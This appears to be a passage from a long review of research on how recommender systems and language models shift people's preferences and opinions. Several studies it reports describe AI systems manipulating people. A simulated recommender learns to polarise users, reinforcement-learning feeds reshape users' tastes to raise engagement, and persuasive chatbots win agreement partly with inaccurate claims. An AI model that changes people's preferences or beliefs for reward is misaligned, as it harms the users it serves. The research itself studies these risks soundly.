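Such a change is also hard to recognise in the data. In the same paper, Ashton and Franklin point out that when a system keeps learning from its users, an observer may be unable to tell whether its predictions have improved, the users have changed by themselves, or the system has changed their behaviour to suit its target. The sleep-reminder experiment had this problem too.

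### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of predictions that influence what they predict. In one example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises when the model with those settings is in use, and z is one case drawn from it. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about that case. The average loss, which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk, is

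PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

where E means the average. Two different kinds of model could count as a solution:

Optimal: θₒ = argmin E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Stable: θₛ = argmin E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₛ)

In both lines, argmin means "the θ for which this quantity is smallest". Finding the optimal model means comparing each candidate's errors on the behaviour that candidate would produce. The current model is stable if no other model would better predict the behaviour that the current model already produces, in which case retraining on the latest data gives the same model again.

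An example adapted from the paper's biased coin shows how the two can differ. Suppose the feed shows a "match score" on pottery videos, which is its forecast of the percentage chance that Ines will watch to the end. At a score of 50, that chance would be 60%. Each extra point raises it by a quarter of a percentage point, because the score itself sways her a little. If the feed starts with a score of 60, she finishes 62.5% of the videos. The feed retrains and shows 62.5, and she finishes 63.1%. The process settles at the stable model, which shows a score of 63.3 and forecasts exactly right.

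Now suppose the feed shows 70 instead. Ines finishes 65% of the videos, so the forecast is five points too high. But its average squared error is 0.230, slightly less than the stable model's 0.232, because someone who finishes 65% of videos is a little more predictable than someone who finishes 63.3%. The optimal model therefore overestimates how many videos she will finish.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function has a suitable shape and small changes to the model cause only small changes in behaviour. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close. If any of the conditions for retraining fails, the model may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that sudden jumps in behaviour are common in practice, because people often act on a prediction only when it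 passes a threshold. A feed has thresholds too, since a tiny difference in score can decide whether Ines sees a post.

A stable system predicts people reliably but may not serve them well, because the loss measures only prediction errors. The system could be equally stable with a reader who enjoys her evenings and one who wishes she could stop scrolling, as long as it predicts both correctly. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape what happens while their forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. Accurate forecasts are therefore no evidence that a system has left people unchanged.

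Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same behaviour, whenever a company uses it. Their theory therefore leaves out the effect of what people saw earlier, which matters for induced preference shifts. In the example with the quarrels, Ines responds differently to the same posts in the second round because of what she saw in the first.

### Simulations in which changing people pays

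Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied whether a system designed to ignore the future can still start to exploit its effects on people. In one simple test, a program repeatedly chooses between two moves. One adds half a point to its score now but lowers its score in the next round by a whole point. A program trained to maximize only its score in the present round should take the half point, and ordinary programs almost always did.

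The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When the population was large, the programs often gave up the half point, even though nobody had changed the target. The procedure kept whichever programs were scoring well, and some were scoring well because they had given up the half point earlier.

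Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service trained to predict clicks accurately. Showing a reader an article always increased interest in similar articles among readers of the same type. How often those readers came back depended on how much they liked the top article. With population-based training, the system became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The readership typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. A service can therefore get better at predicting its readers by losing those who are hard to predict, even if nobody's taste changes.

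At the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only in systems that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, it caused less. A possible remedy is to move the programs between separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier effects. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

A company can do by hand what the replacement procedure did. If it tries several versions of its ranking for a month and keeps the one with the most returning users, it selects for effects that take a month to appear, even if each version optimizes only for the next click.

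In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) consider a system that openly plans ahead. They say that a system exploits "user tampering" if it has learned to make at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. This definition is useful because it doesn't require deciding whether the system meant to manipulate.

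Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a system that tries to get clicks by recommending 30 articles to one of five simulated users. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on the others. When partisan users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a 75% chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, but they acknowledge that it is greatly simplified.

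The system learned a strategy with three phases. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, although the user clicked on few of them. For the rest of the session it showed articles from the user's own side. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users, but not on the centrist, because nothing it showed him would change his preferences.

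The advantage was small, however. A crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the system kept learning the polarising strategy even though it had little to gain. The small advantage also suggests that a company might lose little by forbidding the strategy, at least in a setting like this one.

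In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured changes in simulated users' preferences as well as their clicks. These users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the system to satisfy. They choose more consistently when they hold certain tastes, so a system can gain by moving them towards those tastes. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction.

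Carroll and colleagues scored the chosen items by three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. They call the changes in taste under the random recommender natural preference shifts.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By original tastes | By "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
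| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best on engagement, the measure a company would normally see, but what its users ended up choosing had no value by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender also shifted people's tastes, though less. In the last row, the target also included the other two scores. This reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the unrestricted long-term system, but brought people's choices much closer to what they would have valued before.

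Companies cannot directly observe a person's true tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. The inferred scores were too favourable to the unrestricted system, but they still ranked it below the system with the penalty. A company could in principle run this check before releasing a new recommender.

In all three studies, the researchers wrote the rule by which people change and made some of the changes raise the system's reward. Krueger and colleagues say the shift in their news service occurs "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting where the system would act on its incentives. The simulations therefore show that standard training methods can find and use a way of changing people that raises reward, if one exists. They don't show that real people change in these ways, or that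 any deployed system has learned to exploit such changes. The possibility deserves attention because companies such as Meta and YouTube had already begun to use reinforcement learning in their recommendation systems when these papers came out.

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative preference change occurs in practice. The papers on performative prediction from 2025 and 2026 advance the theory but don't measure this. The 2026 sleep-reminder study comes closer because it changed a real feed, but it recorded what people viewed rather than what they wanted. A convincing test would randomly assign people to different policies for months and measure what they want using something other than the responses the system is optimized to increase.

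### Older ways of changing what people want

Ines's tastes were changing long before she had a feed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects decades of research on how preferences change. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that the conditions people grow up in shape their core values, so a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. Teenagers are especially sensitive to novelty and the approval of their friends, while older people care more about close relationships. Choosing can also change a preference. After picking one of two similar things, people often come to like it more and the other less, mostly when they had no strong preference beforehand.

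Some institutions change preferences deliberately. Aristotle thought that moral education should shape desire through habit, and schools still try to make children value fairness and self-control. Public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. A good teacher also watches how pupils respond and adjusts the next lesson, so she measures preferences while changing them.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that producers create, partly through advertising, the wants their goods satisfy. If so, satisfying these wants is weak evidence that people are better off. Hayek replied that without other people we would have hardly any wants beyond the most basic. Nobody would want novels if nobody wrote them, but that doesn't make literature worthless. Hayek's reply is convincing as far as it goes. A want can be good even if others created it, so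 we need some other reason to object to it.

Free cigarettes are the closest older match to the example with the quarrels. For much of the twentieth century, tobacco companies gave away samples. These earned nothing at first, but some of the people who took them went on to buy cigarettes for decades. The companies measured demand by counting sales, and their product increased that demand. Inducing a preference shift in order to profit from it is therefore not unique to learning algorithms. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the system also found a different way to shift the preferences of each kind of user without anyone having devised it, but a simulation can't establish that this happens with real users.

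People also change themselves by changing what is around them. *How Individualized Niches Arise*, a biology paper, distinguishes between altering one's environment, choosing it, and altering oneself in response to it. Ines might do all three if she puts a potter's wheel in the spare room, joins a pottery club, and a year later finds that she no longer likes factory-made mugs. *Interpersonal and Collective Affective Niche Construction*, which applies such ideas to social media, draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny's account of how people build the material and social environment that then shapes their abilities.

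This is a feedback loop between a person and her surroundings, and it needs no target. A feed partly works this way, since Ines decides whom to follow and can skip videos to influence what she sees next week. She can see the wheel and move it out again, but she can't see the weights that rank her feed. Other people arrange many older kinds of surroundings too. *Mind Invasion* applies the same theory to the corporate workplace, where employees have to fit into habits and routines they largely didn't create.

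### Value capture

A number can change what people want even if no system is optimized to change it. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley, who both wore step-counting Fitbits. John and Shelley wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

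He calls this value capture, and his definition has three parts. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Something in her surroundings, often an institution, presents her with an explicit version of some value, typically simplified or expressed as a number. That version then comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life, without her adapting it to suit her. The definition covers people who adopt the number willingly, as many Fitbit buyers do. It doesn't cover someone who aims for 10,000 steps a day but regularly asks whether this is making her feel better and changes the goal if it isn't, or people who take their first values from their family or religion and then adjust them to their own lives.

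Value capture can also leave a person's stated values intact. An academic may say throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding, but come to judge her articles by how often others cite them. Nguyen calls this application capture, and it would be hard to detect by asking her what she values.

His main example is the ranking of American law schools by *U.S. News & World Report*. When the rankings began, the schools had different missions, such as legal research or serving poor communities nearby. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that most schools gave up these missions to improve their position, because a school that fell in the rankings quickly lost donations and applicants. Like the provincial administrators with their growth figures, the schools were responding to incentives and may have kept their old values. The students changed more deeply.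 Before the rankings, many had visited schools and thought about what sort of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most seemed to want simply to attend the "best" school, as defined by the list.

Likes and follower counts work in the same way. In Nguyen's example, someone joins Twitter to have fun and meet people, and ends up caring about likes, retweets and followers. A platform can profit from this, because a person who wants likes has a reason to post more and to come back to check on the posts. But school grades, examination results and league tables have long done the same to pupils and teachers, so value capture is not new either. Academic journal rankings had this effect on Nguyen himself. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a feature on his later book, he became so bored with what he was writing that he nearly left his profession, but then he gave up on the metrics and followed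 his curiosity.

Replying to Nguyen in *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth points out that simple measures are also useful because they let people make decisions when their full values are too complicated to apply. Neth asks when maximising a proxy does harm, and gives an example with two goods, happiness x and beauty y. The true value of a life is x + y, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. The best life has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximises happiness alone gets about 4.25 of it and no beauty.

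Whether this is a loss depends on where the person started. If she started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, the single-minded pursuit of happiness makes her worse off, but if she started with 2 of each, for a total of 4, it makes her slightly better off. The same may be true of step counts, which can help someone who hardly ever leaves the sofa but ruin a holiday for someone who already walks enough and has plans to meet friends at the opera.

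### Which changes are acceptable

A rule against changing other people's preferences would forbid most teaching and much of friendship. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, therefore distinguish permissible change from manipulation, and suggest considering two other kinds of preference. Meta-preferences are about which preferences to have, as when Ines wishes she didn't enjoy quarrels. Preference-change preferences are about how one's preferences come about. For example, Ines might be glad to grow to love opera by going with Tom, but object if a hypnotist gave her the same love of opera while she slept.

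Behaviour and preferences influence each other, and Franklin and colleagues use this to criticise a common defence of nudging, that it only influences behaviour and leaves people free to choose. If a canteen puts the salad first for a year, some of its customers may come to prefer salad. A designer who changes people's behaviour should therefore expect to change some of their preferences too.

Scholars have proposed several standards for when it is acceptable to change a person's preferences. One rules out influence that works without the person's awareness, because they then cannot understand why they have the preference. Another requires that the influence engage their capacity for reflective choice. Under a third, it depends on whose interests the change serves, and a fourth allows guiding people towards their own goals but not replacing those goals.

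These standards can disagree about the same case. Ines did not see how her feed led her to pottery, so the change fails the first standard, but it may well have served her interests. The first standard is also very strict, since few adults know why they like the food they grew up with. Failing it is a reason to be suspicious of a change but doesn't settle whether the change was acceptable.

It is also hard to decide when to ask people whether they approve of an influence. Kanwal and Tran propose a standard of reflective endorsement, under which people should still approve of how things went when they look back with the preferences they have at the end. A sufficiently thorough manipulation would meet this standard, because Ines, now that she follows quarrels, might be glad she found them. Asking people beforehand can rule out influences they would later value, since many eight-year-olds would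 refuse the piano lessons that they will be grateful for at thirty.

Kanwal and Tran describe a stricter test from later work by Carroll and colleagues, in which a policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences involved. Doing nothing always passes this test, but often few other policies do. Kanwal and Tran instead combine endorsement with other limits, such as how much lasting conflict a system may cause between a person's immediate wants and her deeper commitments. They offer this as a sketch, and someone would still have to decide how much conflict is too much.

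Brown judges recommendations by whether they help people to be their authentic selves. To him, this means that people act on desires they endorse on reflection, which philosophers call second-order desires, and understand what those desires are. He finds that feeds do badly at helping people act on these desires but sometimes do well at helping people understand them.

Feeds rely on clicks and viewing time, which are weak evidence of which desires people want to have. Brown cites an experiment that let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Although they had no financial reason to do so, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Many people evidently wanted to use their phones less than they did, although this doesn't show that feeds had created the desire to use them more.

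Brown discusses the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". Friends and relatives have always helped people to learn such things about themselves, and a record of someone's behaviour may contain things that her friends have missed. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that if we rely on algorithms to learn about our own minds, we stop making up our minds for ourselves. Brown replies that this applies only to people who accept what the algorithm suggests without thinking. House considered the question that the recommendations raised and answered it herself.

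Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who draws the wrong conclusion from a feed full of posts for conservative Muslim women. She decides that she must be behaving like a conservative and distances herself from her relatives, but the feed was based only on her location, a part of London where many Muslims live. Telling her that "users like you" watched something would not have helped, because she needed to know how those users were like her.

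Brown therefore wants recommendation systems to explain their recommendations and give people more control, though he recognises that these aims can conflict. If Spotify had asked House what she wanted to hear before suggesting anything, she would probably not have asked for the playlist that made her wonder. Brown suggests that a feed could show people which group's tastes theirs resemble and then ask whether they want more of the same.

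## How strong the influence is in experiments

Researchers often express effects in standard deviations so they can compare effects on things as different as moods and votes. If opinions follow a bell curve and an influence moves the middle person in a group of 1,000 by 0.1 standard deviations, that person passes about 40 of the others. Studies of American politics also use a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Affective polarisation, which means hostility between supporters of rival parties, shows up as a low rating for the other party or a wide gap between that rating and the one people give their own.

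### Facebook's experiments with moods and elections

In January 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week without telling them. It hid some posts with positive words from one group and some posts with negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one positive word fewer per 1,000 in their own posts, and very slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, enough to move the middle person in a ranking of 1,000 by about eight places. Word counts are also only a proxy for feelings, since someone whose friends sound gloomy may leave out a cheerful remark to be polite.

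Adam Kramer and two colleagues published the results in 2014. The public outcry made the ethics of online research a prominent issue, according to *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research*. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (2015), Ferrara and Yang looked for the same pattern on Twitter without altering anybody's feed. This avoids the ethical problem but makes it harder to tell whether the tweets people saw caused the mood of the tweets they wrote.

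Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, together ran the next large experiments during the American election of 2020, this time with people's consent. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed some users the newest posts first for three months. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, fewer uncivil posts. But their polarisation, political knowledge and other main attitudes did not change significantly. The researchers had predicted effects that included less knowledge of the campaign and less political participation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

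In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the popular idea that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. For three months, they reduced the share of posts that came from like-minded friends, pages and groups from about 54% to 36% for some of the 23,377 users in the sample. None of the eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably.

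One reason may be that only about 7% of what the typical user saw on Facebook was about politics, so most of the posts that the researchers pushed down were about other things. The experiment also could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. That excludes a dramatic change over three months, but not effects the size of most that later experiments found.

### Reranking hostile posts

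Later researchers did not need a platform's help, because a browser extension can reorder a feed before the user sees it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one on X in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. After three days without changes, the extension was used for a week to move hostile posts down in one group's feeds and add more of them to another group's. In all, 1,256 people finished the study.

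A day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 points colder than theirs did. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 points. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

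The audit by Milli and colleagues had already shown that Twitter's ranking favoured angry political tweets. Piccardi and colleagues add evidence that such posts affect how people feel about their opponents, at least for a day. They did not test whether the effect lasts.

The largest experiment of this type ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, held a competition for ranking algorithms that might do social good, added two of their own, and tested five on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Their sample included 9,386 people, 2,729 of whom kept their normal feeds. One algorithm added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum. Another moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insulting or outraged ones down.

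Taken together, the five algorithms reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move the middle person in a group of 1,000 past about 11 others. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year over four decades, so this narrowing would undo about two and a half years of growth. The algorithms did not measurably change well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and people rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse.

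The evidence that polarisation fell is not very strong. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and the fall in polarisation only just met the usual standard of significance. If the algorithms had no effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. However, all five estimates pointed in the same direction, though only two were significant on their own.

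Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 points on X, but the two figures measure different things. The 2.1 points from the earlier experiment are how much warmer people felt towards their opponents, while part of the 1.5 points came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

Older methods of reducing hostility often have a larger effect at first than a feed does. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 treatments and found an average shift of 5.4 points, which decayed within two weeks. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, gives watching an advertisement, taking a quiz and talking to somebody as examples of such treatments. A feed has a smaller immediate effect, but that effect can last as long as the platform keeps the same ranking.

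### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The experiments with Meta and the reranking experiments all started with people who already used a ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also included people who did not. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

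Switching the algorithm on changed opinions more than switching it off. Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. They became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Among people who had used the ranked feed, switching it off changed opinions by only 0.017 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04 either way. That change is indistinguishable from zero, and the margin is small enough to rule out a reversal as large as the shift from switching the algorithm on.

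Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. X's algorithm showed users more posts by political activists, and some people who had newly switched it on began to follow conservative ones. A user who follows an activist the algorithm recommended will still see that activist's posts after returning to a chronological feed. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

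This mechanism would also explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect when they turned off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram. Their participants had used ranked feeds for years and still followed the same accounts. In a 2018 experiment, by contrast, people became less polarised when they left Facebook for a while, which cut them off from the accounts as well as the ranking.

The two groups on X may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe. People who choose a chronological feed may react differently to a ranked one. The asymmetry remained after the researchers weighted the groups to match on age, education and other recorded characteristics, but the groups could still have differed in personality.

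The algorithm had no detectable effect on affective polarisation or party loyalty in either direction. This is compatible with the reranking experiments, because researchers designed those feed changes to affect hostility. The conservative shift is specific to X in 2023 and appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. A platform with different owners, users or weights might have moved opinions the other way or not at all.

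An older experiment allows a rough comparison with newspapers. Before the 2005 election for governor of Virginia, Alan Gerber and colleagues gave randomly chosen households a free subscription to either the liberal *Washington Post* or the conservative *Washington Times*. Neither paper changed the opinions people stated in a survey, although both appeared to increase support for the Democratic candidate.

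### Advertisements online and on television

A single political advertisement has very little effect. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), by Alexander Coppock and colleagues, reports 59 experiments in which about 34,000 Americans watched campaign videos or something unrelated. An advertisement changed people's opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or just over 1 point out of 100. A sustained campaign can have a larger effect for a short time. When Gerber and colleagues randomised the timing and volume of a Texas governor's television campaign in 2006, they found strong effects on voting intentions that soon faded.

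Experiments on online political advertising have also found little or no effect. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing political advertisements from some people's feeds for the last six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. In the same election, an American organisation spent $8.9 million on an eight-month online campaign against Donald Trump, which Minali Aggarwal and colleagues evaluated in an experiment with two million voters. The campaign did not change average turnout. Turnout rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people inclined towards Joe Biden and fell by about 0.3 among those inclined towards Trump, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

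Brett Gordon and colleagues analysed 663 experiments with commercial advertising on Facebook and found that the typical campaign increased purchases or similar final outcomes by 5%. Bradley Shapiro and colleagues estimated the effect of television advertising for 288 brands from differences between neighbouring areas. For the typical brand, doubling advertising would raise sales by about 1%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the difference between people who could see a campaign and people who could not, while the second is the effect of adding to a well-known brand's existing advertising. The companies that run experiments on Facebook may also have better campaigns than most.

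Targeting seems to be the most novel part of online advertising. In *Measuring Automated Influence*, Susser and Grimaldi (2021) review studies of targeting and find little effect in some, significant effects in others, and a backlash in a few where people found it intrusive. They discuss a prominent experiment in which advertisements matched to people's personality were nearly 50% more effective than generic ones. But fewer than 1% of the people reached bought anything, so the absolute gain was tiny.

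That experiment, which Sandra Matz and colleagues published in 2017, also has a serious flaw. Facebook's system decided who in each target group saw each advertisement, and it favoured people likely to respond. Dean Eckles and colleagues pointed out the following year that the different versions may therefore have reached different types of people. Some of the apparent benefit of matching a message to a personality may have come from Facebook's learning algorithm.

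### Language models and human persuaders

Conversations with language models have moved opinions further than advertisements or changes to feeds have. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), reports three experiments in Britain in which 76,977 people each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The models' task was to change how strongly people agreed with a statement, which people rated from 0 to 100.

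A conversation with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, moved people 2.9 points further than a 200-word message written by the same model. This was 41% more, so the message moved people about 7 points and the conversation about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues then varied the models' information about each person, their instructions and their training. Personalisation, such as giving a model the person's views and background, added less than one point. Models instructed to give plenty of facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models given a basic instruction to persuade. Further training to persuade raised the effect by as much as 51%. In one version of this training, a second model learned from earlier conversations which replies tended to work, and chose the most promising of several drafts. Learning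 from many people's responses therefore helped much more than having information about the individual.

The most persuasive combination shifted people's views by about 16 points, but 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across the study. People may have changed their minds because they were given so much apparent evidence, which they could not check during the conversation.

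An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) also found little benefit from personalisation. GPT-4 wrote political messages for 8,587 people, and messages tailored to the reader did no better than untailored ones. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) chose from existing messages instead, and their results were more mixed. On one of two policies, choosing the best message for each type of person was about 70% more persuasive than other strategies, but using more than one personal characteristic did not help further.

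Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person online, and gave some opponents basic facts about the participants they faced, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would move towards its position by 81%, compared with a human opponent who had no such facts. Without them, it was not significantly better than a person. The increase could be from 26% to 161%, so the much larger British study is better evidence of how much personalisation usually adds. Neither study tested a system that had learned about someone from months of responses, as a feed does.

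In an experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), people taking a quiz chatted with either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each trying to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. They followed the model's suggestion about 68% of the time and the human's about 60%, even though the human persuaders were paid for success. But a review by Lukas Hölbling and colleagues (2025) of seven studies with 17,422 participants found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. Most of the human persuaders in these comparisons were ordinary members of the public, not professional campaigners. Much stronger models have since been released, so the results may understate what current systems can do.

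Skilled people can have large and lasting effects. In a 2016 experiment in Miami, canvassers talked to voters on their doorsteps for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people, and asked the voters to recall times when others had judged them. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that the voters rated transgender people about 10 points warmer, and the effect lasted at least three months. Later experiments with similar conversations mostly found smaller effects.

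*Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* by Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) provides the most useful comparison with television. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. A model arguing for Trump moved Harris supporters only 1.5 points towards him.

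| Influence | What people rated | Shift out of 100 | When the shift was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching one campaign advertisement | A candidate | About 1 | Immediately |
| Months of altered feeds (Stray and colleagues) | The gap between two parties | 1.5 | With the feeds still altered |
| A week of fewer hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | The other party | 2.1 | A day later |
| Talking to a model about the 2024 election | A candidate | 1.5 to 3.9 | Immediately |
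| Average treatment against hostility (Holliday and colleagues) | The other party | 5.4 | Mostly soon afterwards |
| Talking to GPT-4o about a policy | Agreement with a statement | About 10 | Immediately |
| Talking to a canvasser in Miami | Transgender people | About 10 | Up to three months later |

The results all use the same scale, but some opinions are easier to change than others. Someone who has never thought about a particular policy can move 10 points after hearing a few good arguments, whereas most Americans have disliked the other party for years. Participants also gave the conversations their full attention because the researchers had paid them to take part. In ordinary life, Ines would probably close a chatbot that started arguing with her about tax.

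### White's case that users keep control

Results like those for advertising have made some philosophers doubt that online influence is as powerful as its critics suppose. In *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, White (2024) argues against the "control argument" that well-designed apps capture people's attention automatically, people cannot prevent this, and so they lose control over what they attend to and do.

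White's first objection is that most targeted advertising fails. White takes most of the evidence from Tim Hwang's 2020 book *Subprime Attention Crisis*. About a third of clicks on display advertisements are accidental or come from bots. In a 2009 study, 8% of users produced 85% of the clicks, and many people who click are loyal customers who would have bought the product anyway. When banner advertisements first appeared in 1994, 44% of views led to a click, compared with less than 1% today. White suggests that people have learned to ignore them.

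Clicks are a poor measure of an advertisement's influence. Randall Lewis and David Reiley ran an experiment on Yahoo with 1.6 million customers of an American retailer and found that online advertisements raised their purchases by about 5%. More than three-quarters of the increase came from people who never clicked. Even so, a 5% increase is far from controlling what people buy.

The other objection is to the control argument's division between attention that people direct at their goals and attention that a bright or moving object captures. Psychologists now think this division is too simple, because past experience, emotion and motivation also affect what people notice. White concludes that apps do not simply hijack attention from outside.

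But this research only partly supports the idea that people keep control. In one experiment that White describes, people learned to associate a colour with winning money. The colour later slowed them down in a task where it was irrelevant, because the past reward drew their attention away from what they were trying to do. Similarly, Ines might reach for her phone while reading because it has entertained her before. Such habits can make resistance harder, which is what worries many critics of these apps, though White is right that they don't make it impossible.

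The evidence on advertising is also of little use for judging feeds, whose immediate target is usually engagement rather than a purchase or a vote. Guess and colleagues found that removing the ranking substantially reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, but did not detectably change their politics. On X, turning on the ranking increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. The sleep-reminder campaign also increased use. Feeds thus seem better at keeping people on a platform than at changing their opinions, as one would expect if companies optimise them for engagement.

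The existing algorithms do not always produce more engagement than the alternatives. Stray and colleagues found that their alternative algorithms reduced daily use of Facebook by about 22 seconds but increased daily use of X by about 19 seconds.

White thinks online influence can be harmful, and accepts that small effects on individuals can add up across a population, as in Benn and Lazar's stochastic manipulation. But White sees the main harm in value capture, which leaves people with little desire to look beyond what a platform counts. Susser and Grimaldi similarly argue that a targeting system can do harm even if it fails to persuade. To target Ines at all, a company has to collect a lot of information about her.

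### What short experiments miss

Most of these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people and compare them with people whose feeds stay the same, so they can't detect an effect that reaches both groups. Suppose that ranking has led politicians to write angrier posts, that these posts have made everyone 5 points colder towards the other party, and that each person's own ranked feed adds 1 more point. An experiment that switches off ranking for some users would find an effect of 1 point, because the angrier posts still affect both groups.

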